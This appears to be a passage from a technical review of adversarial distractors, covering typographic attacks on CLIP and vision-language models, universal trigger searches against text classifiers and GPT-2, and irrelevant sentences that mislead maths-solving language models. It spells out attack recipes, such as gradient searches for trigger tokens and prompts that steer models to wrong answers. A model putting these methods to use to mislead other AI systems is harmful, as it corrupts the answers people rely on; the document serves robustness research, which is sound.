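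The best-known attack used only a handwritten note. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod when the picture included a note with the word "iPod" on it, and labelled a dog as a pizza when the picture included the word "pizza".

According to the credits published by Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. After the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify pictures, he proposed attacks with text, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that the attacks worked. The team got the idea of using dollar signs from studying CLIP's neurons, which also helped explain the weakness. But they didn't need to search for the word "iPod", because it is the name of the target class.

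Goh and colleagues report 95.5% confidence in the target label, and 0.2% in "meerkat", for a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times. Because the picture has so much writing on it, the result gives little idea of how often a single note on an object would work.

### What nonsense words reveal

Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether CLIP recognises letters or only familiar words. They made pictures of 20,000 English words and 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters, and had CLIP choose the matching text for each picture from 20,000 options. It chose correctly for 76% of the real words and 62% of the random strings. CLIP had most likely never seen those random strings in a photograph, so it must have learned something about letters in general.

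CLIP also connects a written word with its meaning. In another test, Materzyńska and colleagues used only CLIP's image encoder to classify photographs, matching each one with images of the written class names. CLIP correctly classified 15.6% of photographs from 365 kinds of scene and 10.6% of those from ImageNet. These scores are low for a classifier, but random guessing would get only about 0.3% and 0.1% right.

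The team then trained a projection, a matrix that compresses CLIP's embeddings, to discard spelling and keep the rest. The table compares the two versions on ImageNet photographs, where the added text was random words and nonsense strings.

| | Original CLIP | With spelling removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class, no added text | 56.7% | 50.4% |
| Correct class, with added text | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| Correct word identified in the photograph | 62.6% | 0.2% |

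Adding text lowered the original network's accuracy by about 24 percentage points and the altered one's by about 10, although the altered network could hardly identify the words. Much of the drop therefore comes from the network reading the text. The remaining 10 points may come from the text covering part of the object.

*Dyslexify*, a later method, finds the attention heads that carry information about written text to CLIP's output and switches them off. Attention heads are components that pass information between different parts of the picture. Switching these heads off improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on ImageNet pictures with misleading text and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary ones. The small loss suggests that they are not important for recognising objects.

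Writing can also affect CLIP when CLIP can't read it. Goh and colleagues found no words in non-Latin scripts whose meaning CLIP recognised, but the scripts themselves activated neurons for the regions where they are used. A Japanese shop sign could therefore push CLIP's answer towards Japan. As with the traffic light, this is a visual association, but an unsurprising one.

### Handwritten notes in real scenes

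*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a single note misleads a model. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The photographs show 660 kinds of object and 206 different words or phrases. People chose the words without running a search or studying a network.

Each photograph has two edited versions. In one, the team painted over the writing in the colour of the note. In the other, they put the word back in a standard computer font, matching the original ink colour. The models then had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. CLIP-type models did this by comparing similarities, while models that can answer questions got a multiple-choice question with two options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 111 models:

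| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Word in a standard font |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50x4 (OpenAI) | 98.2 | 32.9 | 26.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B-32 (OpenAI) | 96.5 | 60.8 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
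| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

RN50x4, the network whose neurons Goh and colleagues studied, matched two thirds of the photographs to the word on the note rather than to the object, so the iPod example was not an isolated case.

The blank note is a better control than most copy-paste experiments have had. It hides the same part of the scene as the note with writing, so only the writing can explain the difference in results. Repeating the attack in a standard font tests whether it depends on the handwriting. On average, 95% of the handwritten words that fooled a CLIP-type model also fooled it in the standard font. For the question-answering models, the figure was only 62%, so the attack's success on them probably depended more on how the word looked.

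The word on the note was always one of the two possible answers. A control with a third word or nonsense on the note would show how much of the error comes from having any writing in the picture. The two options also exclude the answer most people would give, which is that the picture shows a clock and a note saying "taxi".

Westerhoff and colleagues added the warning "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question, but it made almost no difference. This doesn't prove that the models couldn't ignore the text, since the warning didn't specify which text to ignore, or even that a typographic attack involves text.

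Results from differently trained networks suggest that the weakness is learned. Some CLIP-type models that had received very little training were immune. One was right 74.7% of the time with a blank note and 74.3% with a handwritten word, presumably because it had not yet learned to recognize written words. The choice of training pictures also mattered. One type of network was right on 88.7% of the handwritten set after training on an unfiltered collection of web pictures, but on only 71.2% after training on pictures from that collection that an OpenAI CLIP model had rated as good matches for their captions. Pictures that display their own captions probably scored well, so the filter may have passed CLIP's reliance on text to the new network.

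A more robust image encoder doesn't necessarily make the whole system more robust. LLaVA combines a language model with one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, whose accuracy fell by 65 points on the handwritten set. When Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA with an encoder that lost only 25 points, that version did no better on the set than the original.

### Logos and other items from the web

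An obvious way to attack a model that can read is to write the target's name on a note. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) looked for less obvious attacks. They used CLIP to retrieve about 87,000 candidate graphics from CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images. They then used a text-recognition program to sort the candidates into plain text, graphics with words and graphics without words, and removed any text that exactly matched a class name.

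They pasted each candidate at random positions into pictures from other classes, using only ten pictures per class. They kept the candidates that most often produced the target label, then looked for each one's best position, which was usually along the top edge. The final test used separate pictures, which avoids the main problem with SNAFUE's scores.

The test also includes a check for hidden objects. If $f$ is the model, $a$ the pasted item, $t$ the target class and $s_i$ the correct class of picture $x_i$, the success rate is

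$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i \oplus a) = t \;\text{ and }\; f(x_i^{\text{masked}}) = s_i \,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. In $x_i^{\text{masked}}$, a mask covers the area where the item would go. The team discarded any picture that the model got wrong with the mask in place, so covering the area was not enough to cause the error. This check doesn't show that the particular item mattered, which would require comparing it with random logos of the same size.

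The tasks were to identify a person's gender or age group, whether someone was smiling, the model of an aircraft, and the country where a photograph was taken. Success rates reached 90% in some settings, and some combinations of text and graphics came close to 100%. Items found using one vision-language model often worked on others. The rates are hard to compare across tasks, because changing "smiling" to "not smiling" is much easier than making a model choose one particular country out of 211.

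Plain text worked best, followed by graphics with words. For the class "Japan", the search returned "J^P^N" and a logo containing the words "Japan Cloud". For "senior", it returned "senors" and "Retirement". Many of these items are easy to explain once found, though few people would have thought of typing "J^P^N". Removing exact matches leaves misspellings and related words, so a model fooled by them is still responding to text in the image.

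Graphics without words, the closest equivalent of a traffic light pasted next to a bee, were the least effective. Those for "Japan" were often red and white, like the flag, while medical symbols appeared for "senior" and brown logos for "brown hair". Linking medical symbols to "senior" is a shortcut, because such a symbol is a poor guide to someone's age, but the other two associations are mostly colour matching.

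Qraitem and colleagues also tried describing the pasted item in the prompt. For the CLIP-type models, they added the description to the text for each class, so "a photo of a dog" might become "a photo of a dog with 'cat' written on it". They asked LLaVA to describe any text or graphics in the picture. This lowered success rates by up to 15%, whereas a general warning had not helped. It helped least with wordless graphics. If a model's error comes from reading the pasted text, a description of the text gives the model a way to account for it. An association with red and white shapes is harder to correct this way, although the descriptions of logos may also have been too vague to help as much.

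### Objects suggested by CLIP's neurons

Gandelsman and colleagues generated scenes based on CLIP's neurons. These scenes avoid most of the problem with text because they show objects rather than their names. They are the best candidates so far for examples of surprising associations in CLIP.

The researchers instructed the language model that described the scenes to leave out anything related to the wrong class, and they removed pictures that lacked the correct object or contained the wrong one. In the examples they show, heatmaps indicate that the added objects contributed most to the wrong answer.

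The highest success rate was about 23%, for pictures of dogs that CLIP labelled as deer. For ships labelled as trucks, the rate was under 6%, but none of the three comparison methods succeeded at all. One of these methods measured a neuron's importance by switching it off and recording the change in CLIP's output. This works poorly because other neurons can compensate for the missing one. Gandelsman and colleagues instead traced the neuron's influence through the later attention layers.

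ViT-B-32, the main network studied, also appears in the table of handwritten notes. One word lowered its accuracy by about 36 points, more than any of the neuron-derived scenes did. The two sets of pictures differ too much for a precise comparison, but writing the target's name is evidently a much easier way to fool this network.

The cause of the errors in the generated scenes is also less certain. A description that puts a dog in a forest might make CLIP answer "deer" for ordinary reasons, and only the language model's judgement kept such details out.

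### Evidence on newer models

None of these attacks on CLIP used optimization to design the inserted item. DASH used optimization against question-answering models, but to find whole photographs rather than items to paste.

Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), whose high scores make it plausible that the strongest current systems rarely choose the word on a sticky note over a plainly visible object. But size alone doesn't guarantee this. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma did worse than the 4-billion one on handwriting, and a 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 got only 71% right.

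The problem appears to persist in at least some recent models. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identifies parts of the image encoder that mainly represent written words. Intervening on those parts substantially improved the accuracy of several recent question-answering models on pictures with misleading text, which means the text had been reducing their accuracy. The intervention requires access to a model's internals, so the experiment offers no direct evidence about closed commercial systems.

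The attacks also rely less on a person to choose the words. *QuISE* (2026) describes earlier work in which a vision-language model wrote misleading text to suit the picture, and other work that planned the wording and position together to fit the scene. A sign on a shop front is harder to dismiss than a note stuck to an apple, because signs usually carry real information about the place.

This makes it difficult to remove the weakness by making models ignore text. Someone who asks which medicine is in a bottle needs the model to read the label. CLIP's image encoder processes the picture without access to the user's question, so removing its ability to read would also remove the information needed to answer. *QuISE* instead proposes editing the content that is irrelevant to the question, which requires deciding each time whether the text is needed for the answer.

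## Searching for inserted text that misleads language models

Researchers can run a similar test on a text-only model by inserting a sentence into the passage it reads. The passage corresponds to the source image, and the inserted sentence to the pasted photograph. A distractor is inserted text that may mislead a model but leaves the correct answer unchanged.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

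Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't move the word "dog" slightly towards "cat", so an attacker can't simply follow a gradient in small steps. A reader can also see any altered word or character, as *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out.

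The more serious difference is that a small addition to text can change the correct answer. A picture of a bee still shows a bee when a traffic light is added, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes image classifiers and reading systems as making opposite errors. An image classifier fooled by an invisible perturbation is too sensitive, because it treats two equivalent pictures as different. A reading system may instead be too stable, and fail to distinguish a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 from one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881.

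Text has one advantage, which is that an inserted sentence doesn't cover anything, so hidden evidence can't explain the error.

A fair insertion should meet three conditions. Its wording should be natural, because gibberish is as hard to interpret as a noisy patch. It must leave the correct answer unchanged, which people usually have to check. The same text, or text built by the same rule, should cause errors on many inputs, since a single success could be an accident.

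### AddSent

Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. They suspected that reading systems look for a sentence that shares words with the question, without checking whether it answers the question. Their program, AddSent, builds a misleading sentence of this kind. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows:

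1. It changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list that the researchers wrote by hand. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. It uses about 50 rules to combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
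4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the statement, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer.

The program tries each surviving version at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that harms the system's answer the most. A variant, AddOneSent, adds a random surviving version without testing any of them on the system under attack.

Jia and Liang measured accuracy by F1, a score out of 100 that gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. AddSent lowered the average F1 of 16 published systems from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four systems they studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

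People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. But AddSent counts the worst result over up to five versions of each paragraph, so ordinary mistakes lower the score more. With AddOneSent, people scored 89.2, while the four systems averaged about 43, down from 75.7. Jia and Liang also read 100 successful attacks and found only one in which the added sentence could pass for a real answer to the question.

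They compared these sentences with a second attack, AddAny, which tries out sequences of ten words with no regard for grammar. The table gives F1 scores when both attacks target a single system, BiDAF:

| System answering the questions | No added text | AddSent | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (the target) | 75.5 | 34.3 | 4.8 |
| Several BiDAF networks combined | 80.0 | 37.4 | 46.4 |
| Match-LSTM | 71.4 | 32.7 | 58.4 |
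| Several Match-LSTM networks combined | 75.4 | 34.8 | 60.5 |

The gibberish does far more damage to its target but loses much of its effect on other systems, while the readable sentences work about equally well on all four. One would expect this if all the systems had learned to match words and the gibberish also exploited quirks of BiDAF. The comparison somewhat favours AddSent, though, because it chooses from at most five sentences and will often pick the same one for different systems.

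Jia and Liang raised BiDAF's score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4 by training it on paragraphs that included AddSent's unedited sentences. When they changed the list of fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph, the score fell to 39.2. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, so the training had mostly replaced one shortcut with another. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes later work that used more varied distractors to prevent this.

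AddSent confirmed a weakness that its inventors already suspected. It has no way of finding one that nobody has thought of.

### Universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short sequences of tokens that cause a chosen error when added to any input. They call such a sequence a trigger, although in this case nobody has planted it. The search has five steps:

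1. Put a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of each trigger token.
3. Use the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary replaced the current one.
4. Try the most promising replacements and keep those that lower the actual loss most.
5. Repeat with new batches.

The estimate in the third step is

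$$\Delta L(w) \approx (e_w - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} L$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_w$ that of the candidate. Suppose the current token is at $(0,0)$ and the gradient is $(1,-2)$. A candidate at $(1,1)$ should change the loss by $1-2=-1$, and one at $(-1,1)$ by $-1-2=-3$, so the second looks better. The formula assumes that the loss changes along a straight line, which is doubtful over a jump from one word to another. The fourth step corrects for this.

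In one experiment, the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express an opinion, since the search could otherwise return words like "amazing". Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive reviews reduced a model's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. The trigger meets the third condition but not the first, and it reveals little about what the model had learned.

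Single words were easier to interpret. Models trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, classify whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Adding "nobody" before the second sentence changed one model's answer to "contradiction" on 99.4% of the entailment pairs, and adding "sad" changed it to "neutral" on 94.2% of them. However, these words may well change the correct answers too. "Nobody" suggests a denial, and if "sad" describes someone in the second sentence, the first sentence may no longer support it. Some of these "errors" may therefore be reasonable interpretations of ungrammatical sentences.

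For SQuAD, the team fixed a false answer and searched for words to put around it. With "new york" as the false answer, one trigger made BiDAF give that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions, compared with 16.9% when they inserted only "new york". When they replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and kept the other words, the rate was 49.2%. When they also cut each question to the word "where", the attack always worked. BiDAF seems to have relied heavily on finding a place name in the right surroundings, whatever the question was about.

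The method worked on a text generator too. Six nonsensical tokens made GPT-2 produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples.

### Comparing triggers with word counts

Wallace and colleagues then asked whether the training data could explain the triggers. For each word in SNLI's second sentences, they measured its association with each label by pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

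PMI is zero if the word $w$ and the label $c$ occur together as often as chance would predict. If a third of all pairs have the label "contradiction" but 90% of a word's occurrences are in such pairs, the PMI is $\log(0.9 \div 0.333)$, or about 1. The team added 100 to the counts so that a few occurrences of a rare word would not produce a high score.

Most of the triggers scored near the top for their target label. "Nobody" ranked first of all words for contradiction, and "sleeping" and "cats" were above the 99.9th percentile. Some scored lower, such as "conspicuous", which was only in the 22nd percentile for entailment.

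The reverse test is more convincing. The team took high-scoring words for contradiction from the count and put them in front of entailment sentences, without running a search. Accuracy fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". Anyone who had counted the words could have found the association between "tv" and contradiction, even though a television has nothing obvious to do with contradiction.

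For SQuAD, they counted the words that appear within four tokens of the correct answer to each type of question. They made 20 triggers from the top-scoring words and kept the best. The table shows how often BiDAF gave the false answer, as a percentage:

| Question type | False answer alone | Best trigger from word counts | Trigger from gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
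| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 34.4 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 39.4 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 42.9 |

Here the counts explain much less. "Because" has the highest score before answers to "why" questions, but other words in the successful triggers never appear near such answers. The count also doesn't account for word order. When the team shuffled the words of the "why" trigger, its average success fell from 31.6% to 1.7%. A count of whole phrases might therefore have explained more, so the association may still be in the data.

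### Natural phrases from a text generator

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), Song, Yu and colleagues produced the closest textual counterpart of a BigGAN patch by searching the latent space of a text generator instead of choosing tokens one at a time. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already searched latent spaces for both images and text, but it made a separate change for each input.

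The generator turns a list of random numbers $n$ into a phrase. The program puts the phrase in front of a batch of texts, computes the classifier's loss on the correct labels, and adjusts $n$ to raise that loss:

$$n_{k+1} = \Pi\big[\,n_k + \eta\,\nabla_n L\,\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ keeps the result within a fixed distance of the starting point, because this generator, too, does worse on unusual inputs. Choosing a word is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so the program uses a smooth approximation. It generates 256 phrases from different starting points, then picks one that lowers the classifier's accuracy and has high probability under GPT-2.

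Song and colleagues also ran a control without the gradient search, in which they took 256 random phrases from the generator and kept the most damaging one. This is the control that SNAFUE lacked. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy, as a percentage, with triggers of eight words:

| Correct label | No trigger | Latent search | Best random phrase | Wallace and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
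| Positive review | 89.0 | 27.0 | 43.2 | 15.5 |
| Negative review | 82.6 | 8.6 | 39.7 | 2.9 |
| Entailment | 89.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Neutral | 86.5 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Contradiction | 79.8 | 26.8 | 42.8 | 23.0 |

On reviews, the latent search clearly helped, though selecting from random phrases accounts for more than half of the drop. On entailment, the search added nothing, probably again because the correct answer changes. One successful trigger was "he was jailed". If the first sentence doesn't mention jail, a second sentence that starts this way no longer follows from it, and almost any unrelated claim would have the same effect.

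The reviews are a better test, since Song and colleagues also excluded words that express an opinion. The phrase "combined energy efficiency", which expresses no opinion of a film, reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 20.0%. Another trigger has a gloomier tone, mentioning an accident and empty windows. In the early work on text, the energy phrase is about the closest equivalent to the copy-paste attack that puts a traffic light next to a bee. The natural next step would be to test whether other phrases about energy or efficiency also make negative reviews look positive. Without that test, it is unclear whether the topic matters or only those three words.

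The phrases were more fluent than earlier triggers but not very natural. When raters compared a new trigger with an old one, 78% chose the new one as more natural and 11% chose the old one. When they judged texts one at a time, 44% called texts with the new triggers natural, compared with 23% for the old triggers and 83% for unaltered text. The raters earned one cent per judgement, so they may not have read carefully.

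The attack also partly transferred to another network. Song and colleagues optimized phrases against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, and tested them on BERT, a newer and more accurate model. BERT's accuracy fell by 51 percentage points on negative reviews and by 14 on positive ones.

### Recent searches for fluent text

All these experiments used small models, each trained for one task. More recent searches can use a language model to write the text, which makes it much easier to keep the text fluent. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), for example, includes instructions for a language model to blend an unrelated sentence into a text without removing or changing any of the original information.

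Even fluent inserted text may change the correct answer. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extended Wallace and colleagues' search with a filter for common patterns of word types, such as adverb, adjective and noun, and a penalty for phrases to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability. One result was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which makes a classifier label positive film reviews as negative. A person who read that phrase in a review might also conclude that the reviewer disliked the film.

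In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that steer a language model without mentioning the task. The instructions come before the question, so they are not quite distractors. A language model writes 24 candidates, and a filter rejects any that contain forbidden words, such as "equation" for mathematics. The search tests the rest on training questions, keeps the best five and asks the language model for 24 variations. It runs for three rounds, then makes the final choice on separate questions and reports the results on a third set. The search needs only the model's answers.

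In one test, researchers tried to make models choose the first option in multiple-choice questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the largest model (27 billion parameters) did so 99.7% of the time with a prompt found by search, compared with 92.2% when the instructions told it to pick the first answer. Gibberish prompts from a similar search reached only 56.7%, so the meaning of the words evidently mattered. But the researchers had asked for prompts about coming first, which hint at the desired answer without using the task's vocabulary, so the prompt's success is less surprising.

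To get wrong answers, the researchers asked for prompts about misdirection. With these prompts, the four models answered 72% to 81% of GPQA questions wrongly. Random guessing among four options would get 75% wrong, so the prompts may have done little more than stop the models from working out the answer. Gibberish worked about as well on three of the four models.

The prompts also transferred poorly. The model OLMo scored 89.7% on school mathematics problems with a prompt found for those problems, but 14.2% on the same problems with a prompt found for medical questions. Batorski and colleagues think the effects depend on the particular combination of model and task. If the medical prompt told the model to answer with a letter, that could be a simpler explanation for the lower score.

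### A text version of SNAFUE

None of these methods retrieves existing sentences the way SNAFUE retrieves photographs, but Casper and colleagues proposed a text version in the SNAFUE paper. Because discrete words are hard to optimize, they suggested optimizing an insertion into the model's internal activations, then searching a collection of ordinary phrases for those with similar activations. They expected this to compete with existing methods that rely on people to write the phrases or train a language generator by reinforcement learning, which can be unstable and require a lot of compute.

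Nobody appears to have published a working version of this search, although one could exist under another name. Casper and colleagues (2023) describe SNAFUE as a method for vision models. The closest work may be *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), which sets the task of writing fluent text that activates a chosen feature inside a language model. If that feature contributed to a wrong answer, the text would be a candidate distractor. Graham and colleagues found that existing methods struggle to produce text that is both fluent and strongly activates the feature, and they improved one method by having a language model or a diffusion model help with the rewriting. Retrieving sentences that people had already written would avoid the fluency problem.

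Adapting SNAFUE to text would bring other difficulties. A language model's activations for a phrase depend on the text before it, so a program couldn't embed each phrase once and reuse the result as safely as SNAFUE does with photographs. An optimized insertion might also produce activations unlike those of any real phrase. SNAFUE filters out pictures of the target class, but there is no simple equivalent for text, so someone would have to check that each retrieved sentence leaves the correct answer unchanged. AddSent needed three people per sentence for this check.

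## Irrelevant sentences and current reasoning models

AddSent and the universal triggers misled small systems trained for a single task. Researchers have since tested general-purpose language models by adding irrelevant sentences to questions, mostly in school arithmetic. Arithmetic suits these tests because each question has one numerical answer, and when a model gets it wrong, a reader can often work out whether the model used a number from the added sentence.

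A drop in accuracy alone doesn't make a copy-paste attack. The researchers predicted that the traffic light would change the bee's label to "fly", and it did. If a sentence about the weather makes a model give many different wrong answers, the model is easy to distract, but those errors don't show what it associates with the weather.

### A father's age

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a test called GSM-IC from GSM8K, a collection of over 8,000 school arithmetic questions. In one question, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence says that Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica twenty years ago. (This makes him 14 when Claire was born, but Jessica is still 24.)

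"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" describes a test set of 58,052 questions, made by adding irrelevant sentences to 100 math questions. The researchers filled in templates to write these sentences instead of searching for ones that fooled a model. They varied whether the sentence fitted the topic, whether it mentioned a relative of someone in the question or a stranger, and whether its number was similar in size to the other numbers in the question. They checked by hand that the sentences left the answers unchanged.

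"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" tested Codex and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models that are now outdated. With one worked example in the prompt, Codex answered 95 of the 100 original questions correctly. This overstates its ability, because the paper used only questions that at least one prompting method could solve. Of the questions that the standard prompts solved without an irrelevant sentence, at most 18% were still answered correctly with every type of irrelevant sentence.

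The 18% is a poor guide to how often a typical sentence causes an error, because even rare errors add up over many versions of a question. If a question has 40 versions and a model gets each one wrong 4% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all 40 right only about 20% of the time, since $0.96^{40} \approx 0.20$.

The models could still solve the questions. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question, at least one was correct 99.7% of the time. Taking the most common answer improved accuracy, as did telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information.

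The size of the added number made little difference, but the sentence's word overlap with the question mattered. This would make sense if the models tended to use any quantity attached to the people in the question. But accuracy can't confirm that, because every wrong answer lowers it equally, whether or not the model used the added number.

### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote distractors that look more relevant. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with changeable names and numbers, then added statements that don't affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He still has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis.

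Both Llama3-8B, a small open model, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. This error is much closer to a copy-paste attack than the overall result on GSM-IC, because the wrong answer follows directly from the inserted clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues also noticed that models often treated the word "discount" as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context. They suspect that the training data contained similar questions in which such statements did require an operation.

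Every model tested lost accuracy. Phi-3-mini's fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, among the strongest models in the test, declined significantly. Adding eight worked versions of the same question to the prompt, without the irrelevant clause, made no clear difference for several models, although some weaker models improved a lot. Examples that had irrelevant clauses of their own didn't help Llama3-8B either, whereas Shi and colleagues had found that such examples consistently helped.

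The clauses may be harder to recognise as irrelevant. The word "but" before the small kiwis suggests that their size matters, and a child might well subtract them. Shi and colleagues cite psychology studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and even adults, so human scores on the kiwi questions would be useful too.

The models' subtraction of five kiwis is evidence that they had learned to turn certain phrases into certain operations. This is a narrower claim than Mirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that the models match patterns and can't perform genuine logical reasoning. The experiment doesn't show the broader claim, because someone who subtracts the kiwis has misjudged what the question is asking and can still reason correctly from that misreading.

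### Cats, savings and the number 175

The sentence that attracted the most attention has nothing to do with arithmetic. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for text that would cause errors when added to any maths question. Their search works as follows:

1. GPT-4o adds a phrase before or after a question, and revises it up to 20 times.
2. DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to run than a reasoning model, answers each version. Another model compares the answer with the correct one.
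3. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 answers the versions that V3 got wrong.
4. People check whether the successful versions still have the same meaning, and look for phrases that could work on other questions.

V3 had answered 1,618 of the original questions correctly. The search found modified versions of 574 of these that V3 got wrong, and R1 also got 114 of the modified versions wrong. But human reviewers found that only 60% of the modified questions had kept their meaning, and that R1's answer was really wrong in about 80% of those, so only about 55 of the 114 apparent successes were real.

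The first stage also gives a model many chances to make a mistake. If a model makes random mistakes on 2% of its attempts, it will make at least one mistake in 20 attempts on about a third of the questions, since $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$. V3's 35% failure rate in the search therefore isn't, on its own, evidence that the added text had any effect.

Rajeev and colleagues kept three phrases for a separate test on 225 maths problems. One advises the reader to save at least 20% of their earnings, one mentions that cats sleep for most of their lives, and one asks whether the answer could be around 175. The paper's first version, from March 2025, gives these increases in the error rate:

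| Model | Savings advice | Cat fact | "Around 175" | Error with any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 times | 1.0 times | 2.0 times | 3.0 times (1.5% → 4.5%) |
| Smaller model trained on R1's answers | 1.94 times | 1.24 times | 1.24 times | 2.83 times (2.8% → 8.0%) |

According to the abstract, the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. If the paper lists the phrases in the same order throughout, the detailed results don't support this, because R1 made no more mistakes with the cat fact than without it, and the smaller model made about a quarter more.

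The last column has a more serious problem because it counts a question as an error if any of the three phrases leads to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. With a random error rate of 1.5%, the chance of at least one mistake in three attempts is $1 - 0.985^3 \approx 4.4\%$. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives about 8.2%. Both figures almost exactly match the reported rates. Three phrases with no effect could therefore produce the main result, unless the baseline also allowed three attempts, which is unclear from the paper.

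The increases for single phrases don't have this problem. But although the team averaged over repeated runs, a doubling of the error rate from 1.5% to 3% means only three or four more wrong answers in 225 questions.

### Four more errors in a hundred

Suppose an added sentence raises a model's error rate from 2% to 6%. The rate has tripled, but the model gets only 4 more questions wrong in every 100. The same 4 extra errors would raise a 40% error rate by only a tenth, to 44%. Readers therefore need the error rates with and without the added sentence to judge its effect.

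The four errors could also be chance. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the error rates without and with the sentence, and the model answers $n$ questions each way, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 percentage points, so a 4-point difference isn't very surprising even if the irrelevant sentence has no effect. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.9 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation for a 4-point difference.

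Asking each question several times helps to identify which ones the irrelevant sentence affects. If a model solves a question nine times out of ten with or without the sentence, then comparing one attempt of each kind will show a change from right to wrong 9% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.1$), and from wrong to right just as often. A list of questions that changed from right to wrong is therefore misleading unless it comes with a count of those that changed the other way.

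Added length alone may also make a question harder, so the effect of an inserted sentence should be compared with that of neutral text of the same length in the same place. For the kiwis, this could be a remark that Sunday was a bit cooler than average. *TEMPER* (2026) describes a control of this type for maths problems rewritten in emotional language. At matched lengths, the emotional versions lowered the accuracy of four models, while neutral, wordy versions didn't. Some emotional versions caused errors despite being shorter than the originals, so length can't explain those errors.

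### Tests on newer models

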